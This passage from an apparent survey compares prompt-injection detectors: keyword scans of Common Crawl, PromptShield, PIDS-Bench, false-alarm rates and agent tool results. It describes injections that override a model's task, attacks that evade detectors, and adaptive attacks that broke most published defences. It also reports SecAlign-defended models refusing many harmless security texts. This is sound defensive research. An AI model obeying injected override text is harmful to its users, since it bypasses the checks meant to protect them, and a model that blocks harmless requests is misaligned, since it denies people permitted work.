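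The full page source would have been very expensive for a small research team, but the text alone would have been affordable. Extracting the text discards comments and metadata, but headers are short and could be added at little cost. Page elements and headers together held about four fifths of the injections the keyword search found.

False alarms would have been a bigger obstacle to using a classifier than computing time. In the Common Crawl sample, the keyword search matched about 10,700 pages that had no real injection, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 112,000. Meta reports that its small classifier catches 88.7% of English jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, which would produce 12 million false alarms on 1.2 billion pages. Corll's linear classifier needs so little computing power that it can run almost anywhere, but its false positive rate of 11.2% means it would flag 134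 million harmless pages. A much higher threshold would flag fewer pages, but a test with a few hundred harmless texts is too small to measure how many attacks a classifier still catches when limited to one false alarm per 100,000 pages.

Khodayari and colleagues write in an appendix that injections are so rare on the web that even a more capable detector would still require a lot of manual checking.

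### What the phrases leave out

Checking the matches measures precision but not recall, because an injection that uses none of the 3,963 phrases never reaches a reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were implicit, obfuscated, in other languages, in images or shown only to AI agents, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

The true number of pages with an injection could be much higher than 9,676. If the phrases caught about one injection in seven, as Corll's patterns did in a controlled test, the sample would contain about 69,000 such pages. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the list's recall on real web pages.

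The missing injections must also make the collection more uniform than the full set of injections on the web. In 99% of the collected injections, the text tries to override the model's task, and 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates first. But they built their search list from recurring patterns, including this kind of override, so an injection with unusual wording had little chance of entering the collection.

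Reading random pages that matched no phrase would be a slow way to estimate recall. Even if the search had missed 59,000 pages, reviewers would find only about one in every 20,000 they read. A classifier could reduce the number of pages to review. Running Meta's small model on the full source of a million random pages would take about 480 A100 hours, and a 1% false positive rate would leave about 10,000 pages to review. If the search had missed 59,000 pages, about 49 of them would be in that million. The classifier would miss some of these, but the result would still give a rough idea of how far the published count is from the true number.

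### When to search cheaply first

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google describe a similar search of Common Crawl that added a language model. They first searched for common injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers or articles about prompt injection. Using a large model was practical because it had to read only the pages that matched.

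A second step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover injections the first step missed. Overall recall is the share of injections the first step catches multiplied by the share of those the second step confirms. If the first step catches 30%, a perfect second step leaves recall at 30%, and one that confirms 90% lowers it to 27%.

A keyword search may miss many injections, but it can still provide real examples or show a trend. Google repeated its scan on several snapshots of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Even if the totals are far too low, the increase is informative if the scan missed a similar share each time. It would be misleading if attackers had changed their wording between those months.

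In an email assistant, by contrast, every attack that the first step misses goes straight to the model, so the first step needs high recall, even if it raises many false alarms. Corll reports that the linear classifier from the same study took 0.32 milliseconds per text on average, while the small Prompt Guard 2 took 109. The linear classifier would flag about 197 of the email assistant's 1,000 messages. Sending only those to Prompt Guard 2 would cut the total time from 109 seconds to about 22. But if the assistant blocked only the messages that Prompt Guard 2 also flagged, the pair's recall could not exceed Prompt Guard 2's 44%, compared with 96% for the linear classifier alone.

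## PromptShield and the cost of false alarms

Most text sent to a language model is harmless, so a detector that checks all of it can raise more false alarms than real ones, even with a low false positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of them to be real, it could flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

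Jacob and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley and Saudi Arabia's King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, applied the same reasoning to prompt injection in January 2025. Their PromptShield consists of a collection of texts for training and testing detectors, and a detector trained on some of those texts.

### Chat messages and application data

Jacob and colleagues divide the requests that reach a model into two kinds. Conversational data is what people type into a chatbot without a developer's prompt. Application data combines a developer's prompt with other text, as in the email assistant. They count all conversational data as harmless because it contains no developer's prompt for an attacker to override, and they place injections only in application data.

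The chat messages come mainly from UltraChat, a filtered set of ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS, a large set of conversations between people and online chatbots. The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation and removed toxic messages from LMSYS so that jailbreaks would not be confused with injections. This makes the chat data cleaner than real traffic, which would include those messages. The harmless application data comes from public collections of tasks, such as Alpaca and Databricks Dolly, and from a set of Python programming problems.

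The researchers created injections by applying four published attack methods to harmless application examples. They also added attacks from HackAPrompt, a public hacking contest, and OpenPromptInjection, a research framework.

They then divided the material by source instead of at random. UltraChat, Alpaca and HackAPrompt went into training, for example, and LMSYS, Dolly and OpenPromptInjection into the test. The stock phrases that introduce an injected task also differ between the two parts. They trained the detector on 20,000 texts, about half of them attacks, and tested it on about 24,000. This is a harder test than a random split, but both parts use the same four attack methods, so it mostly measures how well a detector handles new wording and new tasks, not new kinds of attack.

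### Setting the threshold

A classifier that picks the more likely label treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues instead started with a target, the false positive rate they would accept. They calculated recall and the false positive rate at many thresholds, then searched for one that put that rate within 25% of the target. They did the same for the earlier detectors.

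| Detector | Parameters | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa-v3) | 184 million | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| First Prompt Guard | 279 million | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 184 million | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

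At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PromptShield's main detector caught 65.3% of injections. Meta's first Prompt Guard, the best earlier detector at that rate, caught 9.4%. The zeros in the last column mean that no usable threshold brought false positives down to 0.05%.

Meta reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 12.8% in the PromptShield evaluation. The two evaluations used different texts and may also have used the model's output differently. Prompt Guard gives separate scores for injections and jailbreaks, and its injection score flagged even a simple greeting. After consulting the developers, Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score, which was closer to their definition of an injection.

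The table also shows why AUC is a poor guide for this purpose. Prompt Guard's AUC was 0.874 and InjecGuard's was 0.765, yet InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless text to be usable.

Jacob and colleagues regret setting the thresholds on the test texts and recommend using separate validation data. An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic, so the actual false positive rate may differ from the target. The test set is also small for measuring such low rates. Even if all 24,000 texts had been harmless, a 0.1% rate would mean only 24 false alarms, so a few unusual texts could noticeably change the threshold and the resulting recall.

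### One million requests

If π is the share of requests that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one million requests include 1,000 injections, though the real share varies between applications and few operators know it. A false positive rate of 0.1% on the other 999,000 requests would give 999 false alarms. PromptShield would catch 653 attacks, so 653 of its 1,652 alarms would be real, a precision of about 40%. Prompt Guard would catch 94 attacks with the same number of false alarms, a precision of about 9%.

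| Injections per million requests | False alarms | PromptShield: caught | Precision | Prompt Guard: caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 65 | 6% | 9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 653 | 40% | 94 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 990 | 6,530 | 87% | 940 | 49% |

Almost all the requests are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. Most of PromptShield's alarms are real when there are ten times as many attacks, but about 15 out of 16 are false when there are a tenth as many.

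The same calculation shows how many more false alarms a lower threshold would cause. The next table is again based on 1,000 injections per million requests, with PromptShield's recall at each false positive rate. The last column gives the number of additional false alarms per additional attack caught, compared with the row above.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
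|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 49% | 1.1 (from zero) |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% | 18 |
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% | 71 |

An operator willing to block ten harmless requests to stop one attack should raise the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, but not as far as 0.5%.

At a 0.1% false alarm rate, PromptShield would still miss 347 of the 1,000 attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the attacks two production detectors missed were about as likely to succeed as the ones they caught. Missed attacks succeeded 39 to 44% of the time, and caught attacks succeeded 37 to 46% of the time.

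Low false positive rates are still hard to reach, even with newer models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8 to 4.8%. A small trained detector's rate ranged from 1.4 to 7.4%, depending on whether it read a page's code or a simplified version. At 3.8%, a million harmless pages would produce about 38,000 false alarms.

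### What the larger model and the data contributed

InjecGuard and the smaller PromptShield detector are both fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3, so differences in their results mostly reflect their training. At a 0.1% false positive rate, InjecGuard caught 6.6% of injections and the smaller PromptShield detector caught 31.5%. Replacing DeBERTa with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is over 40 times as large, raised this to 65.3%. Both the training data and the larger model seem to have contributed a lot. But PromptShield's training data uses the same attack methods as the test, so some of the smaller detector's gain over InjecGuard may come from having trained on those methods.

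Jacob and colleagues report a clear link between model size and performance, but the pattern is uneven. They fine-tuned six models on the same data. At a 1% false positive rate, the smallest, with 61 million parameters, caught 7.6% of attacks. A 223-million-parameter model from the same family caught 70.7%, more than the family's 751-million-parameter version (55.6%) or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (67.3%). Only the 8-billion-parameter model was well ahead of the rest at every false positive rate.

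More training data helped much less beyond 5,000 examples. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the largest model caught 28.1% of attacks when trained on 1,000 examples, 60.1% with 5,000 and 65.3% with 20,000. At a 0.05% false positive rate, it caught slightly more attacks with 5,000 examples than with 20,000, though the researchers found that results at the lowest false positive rates vary with the choice of validation texts.

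The researchers also trained a version without chat messages. They set both versions' thresholds to give a 0.05% false positive rate on application data, then tested them on each kind of text:

- On application data, the version trained without chat messages caught 70.9% of injections, compared with 53.7% for the version trained with them.
- On chat messages, it flagged 0.32% of harmless texts, compared with 0.06%.

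For a model provider handling a million chat messages, that is the difference between about 3,200 false alarms and 600. An email assistant has no chat traffic, so its maker would do better with the version that catches more injections.

### How rankings change with the test and the threshold

PromptShield's results come from one mixture of texts. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda compared several kinds of detector on four mixtures. They trained each detector on 694 texts, far fewer than PromptShield's 20,000, and averaged the results over three training runs.

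The simplest detector was a weighted sum over words and pairs of words. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are fine-tuned transformers. The detector in the last row of the table combines RoBERTa's score with "structural signals" from handwritten rules. These rules add points when a text seems to override earlier instructions or imitate a developer's message, and subtract points when it seems only to discuss such attacks. As with a keyword filter, a person can check which rules matched.

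| Recall at 1% false positives | Same sources as training | Harmful requests and ordinary tasks | Injections and harmless look-alikes | Larger injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa with structural signals | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |

DeBERTa did best in the first and third tests, and RoBERTa with structural signals did best in the other two. The attacks in the second test are requests for harmful content, so it measures something other than injection detection. All four detectors did worst on the larger benchmark, where none caught more than 12% of attacks.

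The ranking of detectors can also change with the threshold. In the test with harmless look-alikes, the word-based detector had the best F1, averaged over attacks and harmless texts. At a 1% false positive rate, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-based detector caught 23%. At a 10% rate, the word-based detector caught 75% and DeBERTa caught 64%. DeBERTa's results varied so much between training runs that this ranking is uncertain.

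Structural signals raised RoBERTa's recall on the same test from 11.1% to 27.9%, compared with gains of two percentage points or less on other tests. However, adding handmade flags for suspicious phrases to the word-based detector cut its recall on that same test from 23.2% to 1.1%, probably because the harmless texts contained many of the same phrases.

These tests are too small to measure a 0.1% false positive rate precisely. The one with look-alikes has 339 harmless texts, so even a 1% rate would mean only about three false alarms. The largest has 1,993, so a 0.1% rate would mean about two.

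Akinrele and Gowda suspect that much of the weakness at low false positive rates comes from poor calibration, meaning that scores do not match the actual share of attacks. They did not test this. Calibration helps an operator choose a threshold, but the usual correction, temperature scaling, cannot improve recall at a fixed false positive rate. It makes scores more or less extreme without changing their order, so the same attacks still score below the same harmless texts.

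Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to Prompt Guard 2 in *From Detection to Decision*. The scores became much closer to real probabilities, but the classifier missed exactly as many attacks as before at the standard threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught about 1% of attacks, while GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, caught 8.4%. False alarms were unusually likely in this test because 97% of its harmless texts came from *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes harmless security-related text resembling attacks.

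### Agents and long documents

PromptShield contains no tool results, which are much of what an agent reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen other detectors on tool results. To collect results that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for tasks from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker or language model involved. Liu then added known attacks to some of the data and ran the calls again.

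In these environments, a single false alarm can stop a whole task. Protect AI's second classifier flagged 30% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. PIGuard, the successor to InjecGuard, flagged a simple confirmation that a password had changed. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only 0.6% of results and would have interrupted 2% of tasks.

Prompt Guard 2 also did far better here than in the test by Lan and colleagues. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger version caught 69% of the injections in AgentDojo and 58% in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 2% in AgentDojo but 95% in a benchmark of emails, tables and code. Its training data included more than 1,000 texts from that benchmark, though not the attacks in Liu's test. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on injections inside documents and tool results, did best in both agent environments, catching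 82% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench.

False alarms add up over a long task. If each result has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that reads 20 harmless results has an 18% chance of at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is 2%.

False alarms also accumulate within a long document when a detector reads it in sections, or windows, and flags the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows. With a 1% false positive rate per window, the chance of flagging a harmless document is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%. With a 0.1% rate, the chance is still 33%. The formula assumes that errors in different windows are independent, so the real figure may be lower.

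Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms in Liu's test but flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless inputs in the three long-document tasks of *LongPIBench* (2026). Document length may help explain the difference, so an operator would have to measure false alarms on whole documents and tasks of realistic length.

### What PromptShield leaves out

Jacob and colleagues left out tool calls and conversations of more than one turn. Leaving these out makes it easier to treat chat as harmless, but many chatbots now search the web and open files, so an ordinary conversation can also include text from a stranger. All the training texts are in English, and the detector does not read images.

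The researchers also excluded optimised attacks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the text to make it more effective, because these take a lot of resources to produce. In a small additional test, they used handwritten injections that were also meant to influence the detector. One version never got past it, and another did 11.4% of the time. These injections were simple and based on the training data, so an attacker who studied the detector could probably do better.

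## PIDS-Bench: harmless text that looks like an attack

False alarms affect some users more than others. A detector that flags 1% of harmless messages might flag almost none of the emails about lunch and a third of those about computer security. Two public collections measure this problem, called over-defense, using harmless prompts that resemble attacks. NotInject (2024) contains short prompts written around suspicious words. *PIDS-Bench*, published in 2026 in the journal IEEE Access, adds real prompts from public collections and also tests the same detectors on attacks.

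### NotInject and trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject from words more typical of attacks than of ordinary requests. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a harmless collection, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) and three people with security expertise removed words that had reached the list by accident. GPT-4o-mini then used 113 of these trigger words to write 339 harmless prompts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu's example of a harmless request that looks like an attack is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code.

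Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the NotInject prompts, deepset's classifier 95% and the second version of Protect AI's classifier 43%. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for detecting many kinds of harmful content, flagged only one prompt, but it caught just 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. A good result therefore means little without a recall figure. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several newer safety models flagged few or none of the prompts, and the same caution applies to those results.

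If trigger words cause the false alarms, removing the words should stop the alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using the 113 prompts with three trigger words. Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%, and Protect AI's from 53.9% to 23.8%. The rate for deepset's classifier fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%. Trigger words therefore account for most of Prompt Guard 2's errors on these prompts and about half of Protect AI's, but deepset's classifier flags most of the prompts with or without them.

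### How the researchers built PIDS-Bench

Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, of Kookmin University, collected 35,000 texts, of which 18,363 are attacks. They used 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for the ordinary test. About half the attacks come from three public collections, and GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by rewording examples. Most of the harmless texts began as prompts in public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, and GPT-4o-mini reworded every one. The researchers kept all versions of the same text in the same set, so the test contains no near-copies of training texts.

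The difficult set contains 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. Of these, 872 come from existing datasets: 664 from LMSYS (a collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied part of PromptShield's test), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. The researchers selected these with a topic filter. Selecting prompts that a detector had already flagged would have guaranteed high false positive rates. The researchers wrote the other 600 prompts themselves, 75 for each of eight kinds of text, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, role-play and technical documentation.

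To check that the difficult prompts are harmless, the first author reviewed 200 of them and judged three not clearly harmless. A second annotator labelled the same 200 without seeing those judgments or any detector's output, and agreed on 199. The 0.5% that Shire and Kim report as labelling error is the rate at which the annotators disagreed. The three rejected prompts suggest an error of at least 1.5%, which is still far too low to explain false positive rates of 30% or more. Both annotators worked on the project. They agreed less often (75.5%) on which prompts were close to the subject of security.

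### The rules and the classifiers compared

The keyword rules are handwritten words and regular expressions for four kinds of attack, and a single match flags a text. Shire and Kim also trained three classifiers on their own data: a weighted sum over words and word pairs, and fine-tuned versions of two transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They trained each five times with different random settings and averaged the results. They ran four more detectors as released: Protect AI's, deepset's, the larger Prompt Guard 2 and a small Llama Guard 3.

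| | Keyword rules | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | default |
| Ordinary test: recall | 3.5% | about 98.7% | 85.8% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary test: F1 | 0.067 | 0.988 | 0.904 | 0.539 |
| Ordinary test: false positive rate | 0% | 1.2% | about 4.6% | about 0% |
| Difficult set: false positive rate | 22.9% | 38.3% | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| External part only | not given | 31.4% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
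| Authored part only | not given | 48.1% | 41.0% | 22.3% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published F1, the other error rate and the number of texts.

On the ordinary test, the rules had a precision of 100%. They flagged about 72 of the 2,070 attacks and none of the 1,848 harmless texts. But they flagged 337 prompts in the difficult set, where a harmless prompt about security was more than six times as likely to match a rule as an actual attack was. The classifier caught nearly all the attacks but flagged even more of the difficult prompts than the rules did, although its false positive rate on the ordinary test was only 1.2%.

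The rules are a weak example of a keyword filter. The researchers wrote them before the evaluation as a lower bound and did not adjust them. Corll's 75 patterns caught about four times the share of attacks, though on different texts. The test also puts any filter based on vocabulary at a disadvantage, because a topic filter selected the external prompts partly for mentioning things like system prompts. A better list could catch more attacks, but it would still need a way to tell a discussion of an attack from an actual attack.

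Comparing the detectors with each other is harder than comparing one detector's results on two sets of text. A score of 0.5 from DeBERTa need not mean the same as a score of 0.5 from Protect AI's classifier, because the two were trained differently. When the researchers lowered Protect AI's threshold to 0.002, which gave the best F1 on their validation texts, its F1 on the ordinary test rose from 0.904 to 0.929. Its false positive rate on the difficult set also rose, from 21.6% to 32.2%, much closer to DeBERTa's. DeBERTa was also trained on the same sources as the ordinary test, so its higher F1 doesn't show that it would be the better detector on other traffic.

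Shire and Kim did not vary Prompt Guard 2's threshold. They treat it as a general safety model without a usable score, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a detector of injections and jailbreaks, and its example code prints a numerical score. They also suggest that training specifically on injections produces over-defense, but their results only partly fit this. Protect AI's injection-specific classifier flagged the smallest share of external prompts of all seven trained detectors, while the more general Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.7%.

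### Why no threshold was good enough

Raising the threshold should reduce false alarms, so Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on the three classifiers they had trained. They looked for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test and flagged at most 10% of the external difficult prompts. No threshold met both conditions for any of the classifiers in any training run.

The F1 target limits how far the threshold can rise. Even with no false alarms, so that precision is 1, an F1 of 0.95 requires

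2r / (1 + r) ≥ 0.95,

where r is recall, and therefore r ≥ 0.905. The threshold can rise until the classifier misses about one attack in ten, but no further. Within that limit, the lowest false positive rate that DeBERTa reached on the external prompts was 22.6% on average, and between 15.0% and 31.1% in individual runs. The averages for the other two were 24.1% for the weighted sum over words and 27.7% for DistilBERT. More than a fifth of the external prompts thus scored higher than some of the attacks that the classifier had to catch.

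Most of the difficult prompts also score near one end of the scale. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of them a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could therefore clear only a few. Lan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which roughly halved the calibration error but did not change the false positive rate.

A related analysis in the same paper is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the threshold using the difficult set itself, which no operator could do in advance. They report that DeBERTa flagged at least 15.5% of the whole set whenever its recall was 50% or more, but also that it could flag as little as 10% with a recall of up to 92.2%. These results cannot both be true of one training run. A recall of 92.2% could give an F1 of about 0.96. The thresholds they tried when maximising F1 were 0.002 apart. If the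 full search used the same steps, it could not have separated texts that all scored above 0.998, so a finer search near the top of the scale might do somewhat better.

Protect AI's classifier meets the 10% false positive limit on external prompts at its default setting, but it misses the F1 target because even its best threshold on the validation texts gave only 0.929. The 10% limit is also generous, since Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield for false positive rates of 0.1%, though on ordinary traffic.

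### Adding difficult examples to training

Corll gave each kind of attack a harmless counterpart, and Akhi planned to do something similar. Shire and Kim tried a version of this fix. They wrote 419 harmless prompts about security, none of which appear in the difficult set, added them to the training data, and retrained both transformers five times.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
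|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False positive rate, authored prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False positive rate, external prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The false alarms on authored prompts almost vanished, but DeBERTa flagged nearly as many external prompts as before. DistilBERT improved by seven percentage points, but its results varied too much between runs to be sure the improvement was real. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the added examples instead of all 419 made no consistent difference on the external prompts, so the number added was probably not the problem. The researchers had written the added prompts and the authored test prompts in much the same way. The classifiers apparently learned to recognise that kind of prompt as harmless but learned little about harmless security questions in general.

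The repair in *InjecGuard* is therefore less conclusive than it first appears. Li and Liu gave their trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was a sign of over-defense. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts around combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these prompts included. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while recall on attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new prompts lowered the false positive rate only to 31.9%.

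No NotInject text was in the training data, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of prompts from the same request. Some of the improvement may come from training on text in the same style, as with Shire and Kim's authored prompts. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the same work published under a new name.

An earlier step in Li and Liu's training had made the over-defense worse. They added 435 attacks in 17 formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to improve recall on formats their data barely covered. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. Akhi's classifier failed in a similar way after training on attacks in new forms without matching harmless texts.

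Models trained to resist injections without a separate detector can have the same problem. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models defended with a method called SecAlign refused 45 to 65% of harmless texts that combined security terms with words such as "override", even though their training had included harmless security documents marked as safe. They refused 3 to 7% of texts that used such words in other contexts. The test had only 61 texts. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report better results with generated examples set in the context of a particular application. Their detector made far fewer errors of both kinds on their own data, and they found that it also worked well on outside benchmarks.

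The most obvious next step is to add difficult prompts from the same kind of source as the external ones, but nobody has tested this on PIDS-Bench yet. Kale and Vishwanath's success with harmless notices formatted like attacks suggests that it could help. It would require real examples from each new application, and someone to check that they are harmless.

### Words, sentence structure and source

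Shire and Kim suspect that their classifiers react to surface features, such as vocabulary, rather than a text's purpose. They can check this directly only for the classifier that uses a weighted sum over words. The words that count most towards an attack in that classifier include "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines". Terms for systems, tools or context appear in 39% of the external difficult prompts, and terms for overriding instructions appear in 23%. A request for help writing instructions to keep a legal research assistant in its role scored 0.85.

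The evidence about the transformers is indirect. The researchers marked every external prompt that assigns a role, sets up an imaginary situation or tells the model to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59% of these and 25% of the rest. Such phrasing is common in ordinary chatbot use, but role-play also makes up 15% of the attacks in the full collection. DeBERTa also flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly, and a difference between sources remained after the researchers allowed for phrasing.

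One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o-mini had reworded the harmless training texts. These included prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly, but nothing from LMSYS and no prompt exactly as a user had typed it. The classifiers may have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's tidy style with harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also reworded many of the attacks, so style alone could not have separated them from the harmless texts. The researchers did not test this explanation, though doing so would take only one more training run, on the original wording.

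Other studies show that classifiers can respond to where a text comes from. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on attacks hidden in longer documents raised its recall on attacks placed in Wikipedia text. During this training, its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at 3% or less. The classifier seems to have partly learned to treat Wikipedia text as a sign of an attack.

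Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify which of 18 collections a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Since several collections contained only attacks or only harmless texts, recognising the collection was often enough to give the right label. When the training data contained no emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal email is now a standard research collection, Fomin's detector flagged 17.4% of 10,000 harmless Enron emails. When the training data included other Enron emails, it flagged 0.8% of a separate 4,000. Most office email has nothing to do with security, so a detector can flag text from an unfamiliar source even when the text doesn't resemble an attack.

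Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier rely less on such cues, including giving some training texts more weight and removing the part of the model's internal values that best identified the collection. Accuracy on unfamiliar collections changed by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Deleting 14 features that seemed specific to particular collections also hardly changed the results, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these cues cause all of the accuracy loss on unfamiliar collections.

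### Altered spelling, new subjects and new formats

PIDS-Bench also measures three kinds of change between training and use. The spelling test has 405 attacks with altered characters. DeBERTa caught 98.7% of them, Protect AI's classifier caught 90.6%, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4%. DeBERTa had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of alteration. Akhi's similar model, trained without encoded attacks, missed most of them.

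To test new subjects, the researchers took 1,000 harmless texts about medicine, law, finance and programming from collections that they had used nowhere else. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 attacks in the vocabulary of the same four fields. DeBERTa's F1 was still 0.960, but DistilBERT's fell to 0.889. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the programming attacks, though it raised few false alarms on the harmless programming texts. In law, it caught 99% of the attacks but flagged a quarter of the harmless texts, which come from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The share of harmless legal texts it flagged varied widely between training runs. The weighted sum over words also flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, but it caught 92% of the programming attacks.

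New formats caused the most false alarms. The researchers took 333 harmless prompts from the difficult set and presented each in three ways: inside JSON (a format programs use to exchange data), surrounded by other text, and after an opening that resembles a developer's instructions. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the JSON versions, 80% of those surrounded by other text and 92% of those with the opening. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33% of all the versions, Protect AI's classifier 45% and deepset's 100%.

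DeBERTa already flags 38% of the difficult set in its plain form, so these rates start high and don't show how it would treat an ordinary message in JSON. This matters for agents because tools often return their results in JSON. The prompts that imitate a developer's instructions are also questionable as harmless examples, because many operators would want an alarm if an email from a stranger opened that way.

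### How often a real system would meet such text

The difficult set is deliberately unrepresentative, and its false positive rates do not predict those of any real service. The effect on a real service depends on how much of its traffic resembles the set. If a share s of the harmless messages resembles the external prompts and the rest resembles the ordinary test, DeBERTa's overall false positive rate would be

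f = (1 − s) × 1.24% + s × 31.4%.

For the email assistant with 900 harmless messages, this gives:

| Harmless messages that resemble the external prompts | Overall false positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 11 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 38 |
| 50% | 16.3% | 147 |

A florist could probably ignore the false positives, but the same detector would be nearly unusable at a security company. Even the 1.2% false positive rate in the first row is optimistic, because it was measured on texts that GPT-4o-mini had reworded in the same way as the training data. At that rate, with one injection per thousand messages, Shire and Kim calculate a precision of only 7%, an example of the base-rate problem that Jacob and colleagues set out to solve.

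A low average false alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a few people. At a company where 1% of the email is about security, the detector would flag only three more messages per 900, but nearly all of them would belong to the same few people. An operator could check for this before turning on blocking by running the detector silently for a few weeks and counting the false alarms by department.

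## Public contests to break protected AI agents

Most of the tests so far used stored attacks. In a public contest, the organisers set up a simulated AI system, offer prizes, and let outsiders attack it for weeks. The attackers can change their approach whenever an attack fails, which can make them much more successful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

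### Microsoft's email contest

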